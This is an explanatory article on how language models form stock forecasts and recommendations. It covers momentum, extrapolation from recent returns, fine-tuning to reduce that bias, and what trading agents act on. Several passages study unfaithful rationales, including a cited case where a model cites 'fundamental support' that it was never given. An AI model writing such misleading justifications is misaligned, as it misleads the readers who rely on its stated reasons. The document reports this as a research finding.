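# Price momentum and reasoned financial analysis in language models: how one passes for the other, and how to tell them apart

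## Price momentum, fundamental analysis and what a rationale claims

A stock recommendation is advice to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. Banks, brokers and newsletters have long sold such advice, usually with a written rationale. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce both the recommendation and the rationale on request. The rationale tends to read well whatever the recommendation is based on, which may be little more than recent changes in the share price. Most of the terms for distinguishing a recommendation based on price changes from one based on financial analysis come from finance and are older than the models.

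### What a recommendation can rest on

Anyone rating a stock can draw on its past prices, news about it, and fundamentals, which are facts about the business such as earnings, cash flow, debt, and valuation ratios like the price-earnings ratio (the share price divided by a year's earnings per share). Lopez-Lira, Kwon and colleagues (2025) describe two main schools of investment analysis in *Bridging Language Models and Financial Analysis*. Technical analysis predicts price movements from price trends, while fundamental analysis estimates what a company is worth from its financial health and outlook. The two can lead to opposite conclusions on the same day, because a fall in price is a bad sign to someone who follows the trend but a discount to someone whose estimate of the company's worth has not changed.

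*BizFinBench.v2* (2026), a set of financial test questions, provides an example of fundamentals as input to a model. In one task, the model compares two companies. The prompt includes each company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement, management's discussion of the business, research spending, and even the number of employees and their education. Recent market performance is listed last.

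A technical indicator is a number computed only from past prices and volumes. The simplest is the moving average, the mean closing price over the last 20, 50 or 200 days. The relative strength index (RSI) compares the size of recent gains with the size of recent losses:

$$\text{RSI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average gain}}{\text{average gain} + \text{average loss}}$$

so that a stock with nothing but rising days scores 100. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026), which describes a trading team made up of several models, supplies its "technical analyst" with a few more. One is the distance of the closing price from its 20-day average, in standard deviations. Another, the MACD, is the gap between a 12-day and a 26-day average, both of which give recent days more weight, divided here by the price. All of these restate one price series, so five indicators in agreement are a good deal less than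 five independent pieces of evidence. Nor do they all favour buying what has risen, since some traders treat a very high RSI as a reason to sell.

News is hard to classify because some headlines, such as one about a profit warning, report on fundamentals, while many others report on the price. *F$^2$Agent* (2026), a trading system that reads several kinds of data, has an example prompt on Apple that includes five days of news and a window of technical data. One of the headlines is that the stock has reached new all-time highs. A model that buys on that headline is arguably following the trend, though its stated reason would be "news".

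### Momentum and reversal

Price momentum is the tendency of assets that have recently risen or fallen to go on doing so. The same word also names the rule that exploits the tendency by buying recent winners. The standard measure is the return over the past twelve months, leaving out the last one. Dartmouth's Tuck School, in *Detail for Monthly Momentum Factor (Mom)*, gives the exact months. For a portfolio held during month *t*, the return runs from the end of month *t*−13 to the end of month *t*−2. With *P* for the price at a month's end, and dividends left aside:

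$$M_t = \frac{P_{t-2}}{P_{t-13}} - 1$$

A share might cost $50 at the end of one December, $60 at the end of the following November and $57 a month later. An investor choosing stocks for January calculates its momentum as 60/50 − 1, or 20%. This leaves out the fall from $60 to $57, which reduces the gain over the full twelve months to 14%. Whether 20% makes the share a winner depends on the other stocks. The Tuck School's measure compares the top 30% with the bottom 30%, and a 20% gain would not put the share in the top group in a year when most shares gained more.

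Investors leave out the last month because its returns tend to reverse, as Swedroe explains in *Momentum In Factors*. Short-term reversal is the tendency of individual stocks to give back part of last week's or last month's move. The rule in the school's *Detail for Monthly Short-Term Reversal Factor (ST_Rev)* uses only the latest month's return and buys the losers. The share in the example lost 5% in December, so if most others rose that month, both rules would buy it, for opposite reasons. Klement, who writes an investment newsletter, thinks the most intuitive explanation for the reversal is that investors overreact to recent news and then correct themselves. But he adds that the effect has earned hardly anything in US stocks since the 1990s, which makes it a weak reason to bet against last month's winners today.

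Momentum has the better record. In *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, Jegadeesh and Titman (1993) ranked US stocks every month by their return over the previous six months. They bought the top tenth, sold short the bottom tenth (sold borrowed shares to profit from a fall), and held each position for six months. Between 1965 and 1989 this earned an average of 12.01% a year. They tried 32 versions with different ranking and holding periods, half of them with a one-week gap between the two periods and none with the one-month gap that is standard today. All 32 made money, and the profit was statistically significant in all but one. Later researchers replicated the results in international markets and across asset classes, according to the investment firm Alpha Architect.

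The same paper documents limits to this pattern. Portfolios formed on six-month returns gained 9.5% over the following year, then lost more than half of that gain over the next two years. The strategy also sometimes collapsed in the 1930s. In July 1932, it lost 40% as the market index rebounded by 43%.

The cause of momentum is less settled. Jegadeesh and Titman could not decide between two explanations. Buyers of past winners may push prices too far for a while, or the market may be slow to take in news about a company's near future. They found that in the six months after the ranking, past winners beat past losers by more than 0.7 percentage points, on average, in the three days around an earnings announcement. Past returns therefore carried some information about earnings that the companies had yet to announce, so a rising price is weak evidence about the business.

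A recent comparison also counts against treating trend following as a mistake. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) let six language models trade 56 large US stocks in replays of three past markets, alongside textbook trading rules. A rule based on crossing moving averages, which involves no forecast, made 19.0% between January and November 2026 and 67.4% in 2020. No model averaged more than 8.1% in the first period or 25.4% in the second. The 2020 figure overstates how good the rule is, because the stock list consists of companies that are very large today. Holding all of them in equal parts made 40.1% that year.

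So following price momentum does not by itself make a model wrong. But Wang's prompts list each stock's return over 1, 5 and 21 trading days, and the standard momentum measure leaves out the most recent month, which is about 21 trading days. The prompts also contain slower indicators, such as the distance from the 200-day average and from the highest price of the past year. Still, the 1993 results do not support buying a stock because of its last three weeks, and Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, report that model traders in simulated markets extrapolate past returns, with extra weight on the most recent ones.

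### What goes into the model and what comes out

A person or program gets a recommendation by sending the model a prompt, which is text containing the data and the instructions. In Wang's experiments, the model receives a prompt after every fifth market close. The prompt describes the state of the market and the current portfolio, then lists each stock with its sector, returns, indicators, trading volume and up to three headlines from the last 72 hours. It does not include company accounts, so any information it contains about earnings comes from the headlines. The model replies with a list of orders, each with a field for a short reason.

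Other systems use different mixtures. The technical analyst in *Toward Expert Investment Teams* is instructed to disregard news and fundamentals. It returns a score from 0 (a strong case for betting on a fall) to 100 (a strong case for buying) with a one-sentence comment. *E2A-Bench* (2026), a test of how models reason about price charts, requires three to five sentences on the recent trend and a trading recommendation, and forbids the model to list signals it cannot verify. By contrast, *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that combines financial statements, momentum figures and summarised news to predict a stock's direction three to six months ahead.

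A model's rationale is the explanation it writes with its recommendation. When the prompt contains only indicators, the reader knows what information the model had. When it contains accounts, prices and headlines, the rationale may mention all of them, and its wording doesn't show which one influenced the rating. The order of the reply doesn't help much either. In Wang's format the action comes before the reason, so the model has already written "buy" before it explains why. If the analysis comes first, it can shape the rating, but the model may also write it to support a conclusion already drawn from the prices.

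### Two claims in one paragraph

A rationale makes two claims. One is that its facts are true. The other is that those facts produced the rating.

Checking facts takes time and a reliable record. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents on real users' requests, includes a question about the fundamentals of the toy maker Pop Mart. The reply from the model Kimi K3 included the claim that the stock was up 16.6% since the start of the year. The prices and the bank report in the evidence show it was down about 17%. This is a serious error, but anyone with a price history can find it.

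The claim about what produced the rating is much harder to check, because the reader does not see the rating being made. Occasionally an experiment's set-up settles the matter. In *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models traded Chinese stocks on price and volume data alone, and in some runs the stocks' names were replaced with aliases. In one such run, the model bought "asset_0017", noting that its 20-day return of 33.6% was the highest on the list and adding that "fundamental support remains strong". The model had been given neither fundamentals nor the company's name, so the remark about fundamental support cannot describe an input that led to the order. The model did have the 33.6% figure, which may well have led to the order.

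Cases this clear are rare. More often the model has the accounts and quotes them correctly, but it might have given the same rating if the accounts had been bad. A fact-checker would pass the text either way, because accurate quotes don't show whether the rating depended on the accounts.

A rationale is plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it describes what drove the recommendation. It is faithful if it names the inputs that actually drove the recommendation. Suppose a model recommends a stock only because its price has risen, but justifies the choice with a page on margins, debt and product demand. Most readers might find that page convincing, even though it is unfaithful. "Buy, because it has gone up a lot" would be faithful, though it might persuade nobody. A faithful rationale doesn't guarantee good advice, since the model may have relied on a poor signal, but it lets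 the reader judge that signal.

### Stocks A and B

In a hypothetical example, stock A has risen 25% while its earnings have fallen, and stock B has dropped 20% while its earnings have grown. Both prices were flat over the last month, so short-term reversal is not a factor. A ranks among the market's winners and B among its losers.

| | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|
| Share price twelve months ago (dollars) | 80 | 100 |
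| Share price a month ago and today (dollars) | 100 | 80 |
| Momentum | +25% | −20% |
| Earnings per share, previous year (dollars) | 5 | 4 |
| Earnings per share, latest year (dollars) | 4 | 5 |
| Price-earnings ratio twelve months ago | 16 | 25 |
| Price-earnings ratio today | 25 | 16 |
| Trend follower's rating | buy | sell |
| Fundamental analyst's rating | sell | buy |

The trend follower looks only at the momentum row. The fundamental analyst sees that A's earnings have fallen, yet a buyer now pays 25 dollars for each dollar of yearly earnings, up from 16. B offers more earnings at a lower price, so the analyst and the trend follower disagree on both stocks.

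A stock like A or B is a conflict case because its price trend points one way while its news or fundamentals point the other. Such cases matter because when a company's price and earnings have both risen, a trend follower and an analyst might both say "buy", and a reader can't tell from the rating which of them gave it.

A single rating proves little, even when price and earnings conflict. An analyst could buy A because they believe its earnings are about to recover, and the announcement returns that Jegadeesh and Titman measured make that a reasonable guess. The suspicion that an analyst is following price has much support only if their ratings consistently match the price across a series of such conflicts.

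Suppose a program rates stocks by momentum alone. It marks A as a buy, then passes the finished rating to a language model along with A's accounts and recent headlines, and requests a page of supporting analysis. Almost any company's accounts contain something favourable, and the model will find it. Every figure on the page can be correct. The same thing can happen without anyone intending it, when a single model relies on the price trend and then explains its rating in the language of equity research. Can readers mistake a trend rule with fluent text attached for analysis, and which observations would expose it?

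## How models turn past returns into forecasts

The simplest way to see how a model uses a price trend is to give it only a list of past returns, without company names, dates or news, and ask for a forecast. Several groups of economists have done this, which lets them measure how much a recent rise or fall alone changes the forecast.

### From a list of numbers to a forecast

A typical prompt contains twelve monthly returns and asks for the next one. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes how the model produces its answer. The model splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or numbers, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies these vectors by matrices of weights, which were learned in training by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. After the last layer, the model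 picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the forecast is complete.

None of these steps uses a forecasting formula written by a programmer, but the model may approximate an average or a trend because its training text contained many such calculations. The model that Gao and colleagues use has 32 billion weights, and nobody can identify a forecasting rule by inspecting them. Researchers therefore collect the model's forecasts for thousands of return histories and look for the rule that best fits those forecasts.

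### Measuring extrapolation

Gao and colleagues fit that rule with a regression. Let $F_{i,t}$ be the model's forecast, made at the end of month *t*, of stock *i*'s return over the following month, and let $r_{i,t-s}$ be the stock's actual return *s* months earlier, so that $r_{i,t}$ is the latest month:

$$F_{i,t} = \beta_0 r_{i,t} + \beta_1 r_{i,t-1} + \dots + \beta_{11} r_{i,t-11} + c_i + m_t + e_{i,t}$$

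The firm fixed effect $c_i$ is a constant that absorbs any tendency for a company's forecasts to run high or low throughout. The month fixed effect $m_t$ does the same for each month, so a market-wide boom is not counted as a response to one stock's own returns. The error $e_{i,t}$ is the part of the forecast that the other terms don't explain. The coefficients of interest, $\beta_0$ to $\beta_{11}$, measure how much the forecast changes with past returns. If $\beta_0$ is 0.4, a stock whose return was ten percentage points higher last month gets a forecast four points higher.

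A positive coefficient isn't necessarily a mistake, because a good forecaster would have positive coefficients too if rising stocks kept rising from month to month. So the economists run the regression again, replacing the forecast with the return that actually followed. Extrapolation is the amount by which the model's coefficient exceeds the actual one. When actual returns tend to reverse, the actual coefficient is negative, so a positive model coefficient is wrong in sign as well as size.

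An artificial series makes the size of the error easy to calculate. Suppose that returns have a mean of zero and follow

$$x_t = \rho\, x_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

where $\rho$ is the persistence, the share of one period's return that carries over to the next on average. The best forecast is $\rho$ times the last return. If $\rho$ is 0 and the last return was +10%, the past is no help and the correct forecast is the mean. A model that behaves as if $\rho$ were 0.3 forecasts +3%, which is three points too high. The same habit gives different errors on other series:

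| True persistence | Correct forecast after +10% | Forecast with a fixed habit of 0.3 | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +6% | +3% | −3 |
| 0.3 | +3% | +3% | 0 |
| 0 | 0% | +3% | +3 |
| −0.3 | −3% | +3% | +6 |

A forecaster who ignores persistence therefore overreacts most where returns persist least, and can even underreact where they persist strongly.

### GPT-4o in a stock-ranking contest

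Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,283 past contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by the return they expected over the coming week. The economists gave GPT-4o the last twelve weekly returns of the same ten stocks, without their names, and asked it to rank them. They then regressed its ranks on the twelve returns, and did the same for the contestants' average ranks and for the returns that followed. The table converts the coefficients into the effect of a weekly return ten percentage points higher.

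| Which week's return | Change in GPT-4o's ranking | Change in the human ranking | Relation to the next week's actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest week | up 3.9 places | up 1.3 places | none detectable |
| One week earlier | up 0.3 | up 0.2 | negative |
| Two weeks earlier | up 0.2 | up 0.2 | negative |
| Three weeks earlier | up 0.1 (not significant) | up 0.3 | negative, but weak |

GPT-4o was given twelve weeks of returns, but its forecasts relied on little more than the latest week. This is even clearer when Chen and colleagues replace each return with the stock's rank among the ten that week. Past ranks then account for 84% of the variation in GPT-4o's ranking, with a coefficient of 0.91 on the latest week, compared with 0.30 for people. GPT-4o's predicted ranking for the next week was roughly the same as the latest week's ranking.

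They also summarise the fading weights in two numbers by fitting a curve in which the weight on the return *s* weeks back is proportional to $\lambda_2^s$ and $\lambda_1$ scales the whole response. A smaller $\lambda_2$ means that the weights fade faster. It is 0.07 for GPT-4o, so each week's return counts for 7% as much as the following week's, and 0.28 for the human contestants. Their overall measure of extrapolation, $\lambda_1(1-\lambda_2)$, is 38.0 for the model and 12.2 for the people. Part of that gap comes from a difference in information, since the contestants knew which companies they were ranking and could read the news, while GPT-4o had only the returns.

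The human contestants reacted almost twice as strongly to a fall in the latest week as to a rise, while GPT-4o reacted slightly more to a rise. Falls in earlier weeks still had some influence on GPT-4o's ranking.

Chen and colleagues stress that actual returns reversed, but this holds only for the weeks before the latest one. The latest week's returns, on which GPT-4o relied almost entirely, had no detectable relation to the following week's. In the twelve-week contests, GPT-4o's ranking as a whole was also unrelated to the following week's returns. The part of the ranking explained by past returns had a slight negative relation to them, which was only weakly significant after controls for company size, valuation and other traits. In this sample, then, extrapolation looks closer to useless than to seriously harmful. GPT-4o nonetheless reported an average confidence of 0.73 on a scale from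 0 to 1, and adjusting the forecasts for confidence did not make them more accurate.

Memorisation does not seem to explain the result. GPT-4o might have recognised famous return sequences from its training data, so Chen and colleagues built new contests from 2024 returns, which came after its training cutoff. The coefficient on the latest week's return was 25.6, against 23.3 in comparable contests from 2023.

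### The whole market, and human investors

The evidence that people extrapolate from past returns comes largely from surveys. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), Greenwood and Shleifer found that investors expect higher returns after the market has done well, and that these expectations poorly predict later returns. One of the surveys they used, by the American Association of Individual Investors, asks members whether they think the market will be up, unchanged or down in six months.

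Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same question for 438 months between 1987 and 2024, each time giving it the last twelve monthly returns of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They coded its answers as 1, 0 or −1. The coefficient on the latest month's return was 9.17, and those on the two months before it were 5.38 and 3.99. The same coefficients for the survey were 1.42, 0.80 and 0.38. The actual return over the next six months had no significant relation to any of those twelve monthly returns.

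These numbers exaggerate the difference between the model and the people. The survey figure averages many members who disagree, so it moves less than a single answer that has to be 1, 0 or −1. A month one standard deviation better than usual raises GPT-4o's answer by 0.56 of its standard deviation and the survey figure by 0.35 of its own. The two differ more clearly in how long past returns affect their forecasts. The survey members' response fades out after about four months, while all twelve of GPT-4o's coefficients are positive and significant. Past returns affected GPT-4o's forecasts for longer here than in the weekly contests, so the weights depend on the task.

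Chen and colleagues asked three other models the market question. The coefficient on the latest month was 8.9 for OpenAI's o1-preview, 10.6 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.0 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their answers also correlated with GPT-4o's, at between 0.67 and 0.74. Models built separately by three companies thus showed much the same habit. However, only GPT-4o was used for the stock rankings, and all four models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models remain untested.

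### Whether persistence matters to the model

A sensible forecaster would extrapolate more from a series that trends than from one that keeps reversing. Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o does this by generating artificial market returns with seven levels of persistence, from −0.9 to 0.9, and repeating the market question. The coefficient on the latest month was 5.9 at a persistence of −0.9, 6.4 at zero and 6.6 at 0.9. They describe the result as stronger extrapolation for less persistent series. The response itself hardly changed, but the gap between it and what the series justified grew as persistence fell, as in the table of the fixed habit above. Twelve observations are few for estimating persistence, but they are enough to tell a series that reverses almost every month from one that drifts.

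Gao and colleagues ran a longer version on Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. They copied an experiment in which Afrouzi and colleagues (2023) had asked about 207 people to forecast artificial series. The model saw 40 past values, forecast the next two, then saw the true next value and forecast again. Every value after the first thus received two forecasts, an early one and a revised one, and the test compares the revision with the error that remained:

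$$x_{t+1} - F_t x_{t+1} = a + b\,(F_t x_{t+1} - F_{t-1} x_{t+1}) + \text{noise}$$

Here $F_t x_{t+1}$ is the forecast made at time *t* of the next value, and $F_{t-1} x_{t+1}$ is the earlier forecast of the same value. In the series with no persistence, a forecaster starts with a forecast of 0, sees +10 and revises to +3. The outcome is 0 on average, so an upward revision of 3 leads to an average error of −3. A negative *b* is therefore a sign of overreaction.

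Qwen's *b* was −0.456 for the series with no persistence and rose steadily to −0.260 for a persistence of 1, where each value is the last one plus noise. The human forecasters had shown the same ordering. With no persistence, the correct forecast is always zero, but Qwen's forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as that of the series itself, which was noise with a standard deviation of 20.

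The wording of the prompt may account for some of this. Gao and colleagues asked for the change from the last value, because people looking at a graph also seem to start from the last point. An answer of "little change" is therefore a forecast of roughly the last value. For a series without persistence, that is about the largest overreaction possible short of predicting a further rise.

### Prices, returns and relabelled cash flows

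Models respond differently to a list of returns and a price chart, even though both can contain the same information. When Chen and colleagues replaced the weekly returns in the Forcerank contests with daily price charts, GPT-4o still favoured recent winners, but the coefficients were much smaller and more even, at 6.3 for the latest week and 5.0, 3.7 and 2.8 for the three before it. Past returns explained 2% of the variation in its ranking, compared with 35% when it received them as numbers. GPT-4o may rely less on the trend in a chart, or it may read the chart badly. Chen and colleagues point out that weekly returns are hard to work out from a daily price chart.

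In a separate test of forecast levels, GPT-4o received twelve-month charts for 500 randomly chosen cases, each drawn once as a line of prices and once as bars of monthly returns. Its forecast for the next month was below the historical average with the price line and above it with the return bars. The two forecasts differed by 1.76 percentage points a month, more than the average monthly return of 1.38% in a related sample of full return histories. People err in the other direction and are more optimistic with price charts. The model's forecasts changed little when the question asked for a future price instead of a future return.

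GPT-4o's forecasts were also too high when it received up to ten years of monthly returns as numbers. Its forecasts for the next month averaged 2.0%, while the past returns it received averaged 1.38% and the actual next-month returns averaged 1.12%. Fewer than 1% of its forecasts were negative. So a model might recommend buying too often even if it put no weight on last month's return.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the habit is specific to share prices by rerunning the ranking contests with the same weekly stock returns described as quarterly changes in each company's cash flow. The coefficient on the latest figure was 39.5, almost the same as the 38.8 when the numbers were described as returns. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Green, describes the test as replacing returns with cash flow changes, but only the label changed. The test shows that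 the extrapolation doesn't depend on the word "return", which suggests a general way of continuing number sequences. It doesn't show how GPT-4o would treat real cash flows, which may not fluctuate as stock returns do. Extrapolating real cash flows wouldn't be a mistake if they turned out to persist.

### Asking the model not to extrapolate

GPT-4o can define extrapolation bias and summarise the research on short-term reversal when asked, but this knowledge does little to improve its forecasts unless the prompt mentions it. Chen and colleagues added instructions to the market question they gave GPT-4o, and Gao and colleagues added instructions to the prompts asking Qwen3-32B for monthly stock forecasts. The table shows how much the instructions changed the coefficient on the latest month's return.

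| Model | Addition to the prompt | Change in the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Think step by step | −1% |
| GPT-4o | Choose a suitable statistical model | −17% |
| GPT-4o | Avoid human biases | +5% |
| GPT-4o | Summary of Greenwood and Shleifer's findings | −32% |
| Qwen3-32B | "You are a sophisticated rational investor." | +9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Definition of extrapolation bias and a warning to avoid it | −41% |

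General appeals to reason have almost no effect. Prompts that name the specific error reduce it by about a third or more, which is more than the usual verdict that prompting fails would suggest, but the coefficient stayed clearly positive in every case. The summary of Greenwood and Shleifer's findings also included an instruction to consider whether the recent pattern was likely to reverse. Some of the 32% reduction may come from the model following that instruction rather than reading the data better.

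### Retraining the model

Gao and colleagues then tried to change the weights themselves. They used supervised fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of prompts with the desired answers. To keep the cost down to a few hundred dollars, they left the original weights alone and trained a small addition to them. If $W_0$ is one of the original matrices and *x* the vector for a token, the layer's output becomes

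$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

where *A* and *B* are much smaller matrices and the only ones that change. The method, called low-rank adaptation, usually trains less than 1% as many weights as the full model has. *B* starts at zero, so the model begins training with exactly its old behaviour.

For the artificial series, the training data were about 30,000 forecasting rounds, with the mathematically correct forecast as the answer. After training, *b* lay between −0.073 and −0.003 for all six levels of persistence, and none of the values differed significantly from zero. With no persistence, the standard deviation of the forecasts for the next value fell from 18.9 to 4.0. The forecasts two steps ahead improved much less. They averaged 6.0 when they should have been zero, with a standard deviation of 12.1. Such errors make the revisions noisier, which pulls *b* towards zero, so the one-step forecasts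 are better evidence of the correction than *b* is.

Real stocks needed separate training, because nobody knows the correct forecast for a stock. Gao and colleagues trained on twelve-month histories of S&P 500 companies from 2001 to 2011, using the return that followed each history as the answer. They used data from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested on data from 2016 to 2024.

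| Which month's return | Original model | Actual next-month return | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest month | 0.394 | −0.048 | −0.120 |
| One month earlier | 0.111 | −0.020 | −0.062 |
| Two months earlier | 0.035 | −0.026 | −0.037 |
| Three months earlier | 0.038 | −0.017 | −0.022 |
| Eleven months earlier | 0.025 | −0.019 | −0.005 |

When the previous month's return was ten percentage points higher, the original Qwen model raised its forecast by about four points, but the actual return was half a point lower. Qwen also differed from an investor who follows price momentum, because it put by far the most weight on the most recent month, which the standard momentum measure leaves out. Following momentum would not have helped much in this sample either, since none of the coefficients reported for actual returns on the earlier months differs significantly from zero.

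The correction still worked on later years, but it was too strong, and the retrained model forecast a reversal two and a half times as large as the actual one. Its average forecast also rose to 2.9% a month, while stocks returned 1.1%, which the original model's average forecast had matched. After retraining, higher forecasts went with higher returns, whereas before they had gone with lower ones. But the forecasts explain only about 0.1% of the variation in returns, so the retrained model is still poor at picking stocks. Because the artificial series and the stocks had separate training rounds, we can't tell from the experiment whether learning to forecast one would improve a model's forecasts of the other.

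Gao and colleagues see the result as support for their view that the model learned the bias from financial journalism, analyst reports and investment forums, and stores it in its weights. Chen and colleagues also suspect that the bias comes from human writing. This is a reasonable guess, but neither group tests it. Fine-tuning can change many kinds of behaviour, whatever their origin, and a general habit of continuing sequences would explain the results with relabelled cash flows just as well.

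### Model traders in a simulated market

In the experiments so far the forecasts had no consequences. Ouyang and Sui let fourteen models trade a single share with copies of themselves, or in some sessions with another model, over twenty rounds. The share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 units of cash each round, with equal odds, and idle cash earned 5% interest. A final buyout kept the share's value constant:

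$$\text{value} = \frac{0.7}{0.05} = 14$$

The traders knew how the dividends worked, so they could calculate this value. In each round they also forecast the price at several horizons, with a cash reward for accuracy.

Their forecasts still rose after price increases. After a 10% rise in the latest period, the expected return was about 1.2 points higher for the current period and about 6 points higher for the ten periods ahead. Older returns had less influence. In the forecasts for the next period, the coefficient fell from 0.21 on the latest return to 0.10 on the return two periods earlier. Extrapolation is harder to defend here than from a bare list, because a price that has risen above a known and constant value ought to fall back eventually. But expecting a further rise over a round or two can be sensible if the other traders are about to buy, and in these markets an excess of buy orders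 did tend to come before a price rise.

Ouyang and Sui's conclusion that the models do not anchor their expectations to fundamentals is too broad for their results. When all the traders ran on DeepSeek V3, the price stayed almost exactly at the fundamental value of 14. It was typically more than ten units off with Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o Mini, but close to 14 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. Although Ouyang and Sui report extrapolation across the whole range of models, traders have few returns to extrapolate from when the price hardly moves.

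The traders acted on their forecasts much more consistently than human investors do in comparable research. But for any given forecast, they were more likely to sell a share when its price was above what they had paid, as human investors are. A model can therefore predict that a share will keep rising and still sell it.

When Ouyang and Sui also told the traders to give less weight to recent trends and more to the share's constant value, price bubbles shrank. They report that extrapolation declined as well, but the evidence is unclear because they treat a low score on the relevant scale as pure extrapolation in one part of the paper and a fall in the score as a return to fundamentals in another. The instruction would be harder to follow with a real company, whose value can't be calculated by dividing 0.7 by 0.05 as it can in the experiment.

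### What forecasts from returns cannot show

Most of these experiments cannot show that a model neglects news, because they don't give it any. A model asked to rank ten anonymous stocks from their weekly returns can only use those returns or guess. Its explanations are also limited to the information it receives. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to justify its 438 market forecasts and then summarise the justifications, the main reason it gave was the recent run of positive returns. This agrees with the regression, but the prompt contained little else that GPT-4o could have cited.

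One variant of the ranking contest came closer to a fair test by adding revenue, earnings per share, profit margins, debt and valuation ratios for every stock. Chen and colleagues found that the coefficient on the latest week's return fell only from 38.8 to 36.2, so GPT-4o clearly still relied on the trend. But the regression contains only past returns, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o also responded to the accounts, and it leaves about two thirds of the variation in the ranking unexplained. Last year's accounts are also of little use for predicting next week's price, so an analyst could reasonably ignore them for this task.

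The short horizon limits the other results too. A model might weigh its inputs differently if an investor asked whether to own a company for three years rather than which stock will do best next week. Chen and colleagues cite research in which GPT models predicted daily stock returns from news headlines, so a model that extrapolates from a bare list of returns may still use news when the prompt contains some. An experiment would have to supply both past returns and news to show which has more influence on the forecast.

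## What models act on when they see prices, news and fundamentals

A trading agent is a program that repeatedly asks a language model for buy and sell orders. Its prompts usually contain both recent prices and headlines. With enough orders, a researcher can estimate how much each input changes the model's decisions without relying on the model's stated reasons.

### The decision regression

The usual tool is a decision regression, a statistical fit of a model's buy and sell choices on the features it saw. Gao and colleagues ran a similar regression on forecasts instead of orders. Wang first replays every recorded run to recover the exact prompt behind each decision. For each decision, every stock the model did not already hold is one observation, coded 1 if the model bought it and 0 if it didn't. The features are the numbers in that stock's line of the prompt, such as its 21-day return or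 its RSI.

These numbers come in different units, so Wang rescales each feature across the stocks in the same prompt. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above that day's average. With $b_{i,t}$ for the choice on stock *i* at decision *t* and $z_{k,i,t}$ for the rescaled feature *k*, the regression is

$$b_{i,t} = a + \beta_1 z_{1,i,t} + \dots + \beta_K z_{K,i,t} + e_{i,t}$$

Each $\beta_k$ is the change in the chance of a purchase when feature *k* is one standard deviation higher and the other features stay the same. If the coefficient on news is 0.02, a stock whose news is two standard deviations better than average is four percentage points more likely to be bought than a stock with average news and the same price history.

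This works better for models than for people, because a regression on human investors always lacks some of what they knew, whereas an agent's prompt is on record and the main thing missing from it is whatever the model remembers from training. Models also provide more data. One run in Wang's experiments produces a single return for the year but roughly 2,000 choices about stocks the model could have bought. Choices on the same day are made in the same market and come from the same model reply, so Wang clusters the standard errors by day.

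The trouble is that many of the features overlap. A stock that has risen for a month has a high 21-day return, usually a high RSI, and a price above its 50-day average. If a model simply buys whatever has risen, the regression can credit the 21-day return, the RSI or some mixture of the two, and fit the choices almost equally well each time. A standard measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor, which Zhu and colleagues use to choose features that overlap little:

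$$\text{VIF}_k = \frac{1}{1 - R_k^2}$$

where $R_k^2$ is the share of the variation in feature *k* that the other features explain. Two features with a correlation of 0.95 have an $R^2$ of about 0.90 and a VIF of about 10. The standard error grows with the square root of the VIF, so each coefficient is about three times as uncertain as it would be if the features were unrelated.

Wang's prompts include nine numbers per stock that describe the direction of its price: three returns, two RSIs, the distances from three moving averages, and the distance from the highest price of the past year. They include only one number for the tone of the news. A model that gave equal weight to news and the trend could therefore show a clear coefficient on news and nine imprecise ones on price. This makes a small coefficient on any one price feature poor evidence that the trend doesn't matter, although a large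 news coefficient is still good evidence that news does. Testing the nine price features as a group would be a fairer comparison.

### Buying on good news

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, covers a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022 and a crash in 2020. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 12.1% in 2026 up to 11 November and lost 18.6% in 2022. In 2020 it lost a third of its value in 23 trading days but ended the year up 17.2%. The benchmark tests six models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 3.2 3B. All are small or mid-size, so the results don't cover the most capable models. Each model starts with $100,000, can hold at most ten stocks and cannot bet on prices falling. The instructions don't prescribe a trading style.

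The prompt includes headlines and a news score for each stock. A program rates every story from −1 to 1 using a list of finance words, then gives more weight to recent stories and to those with better confirmation, such as a company filing or a second independent outlet. The model sees only headlines published before the market closed.

Wang ran the periods both with real names and as blind runs, which hide company names and dates. In a blind run, a stock might appear as S01, with its price rebased to 100 on the first day and the same alias in its headlines. This makes it harder for a model to base its purchases on memorized information about which shares did well.

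The 91 runs contain 9,101 buys and sells. Llama made at most 20 in any run, too few for a regression. The other five models give nine combinations of model and mode, because Haiku 5.5 has only blind runs. A higher news score made a purchase more likely in all nine, with *t*-statistics from 2.2 to 7.8 (beyond about 2, chance is an unlikely explanation). An increase of one standard deviation in the news score added between 0.3 and 4.4 percentage points to the chance of a purchase, which averaged 3.0% per stock and decision. That average pools models that trade at very different rates, so even 0.3 points would be a lot for a model that rarely buys.

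No other feature affected buying as consistently. Relative volume, a stock's trading volume compared with its usual level, increased buying significantly in six of the nine combinations. Wang concludes that the agents "trade attention". The volume result fits this conclusion, but the news score measures how favourable coverage is rather than how much there is, so a heavily covered scandal would lower it.

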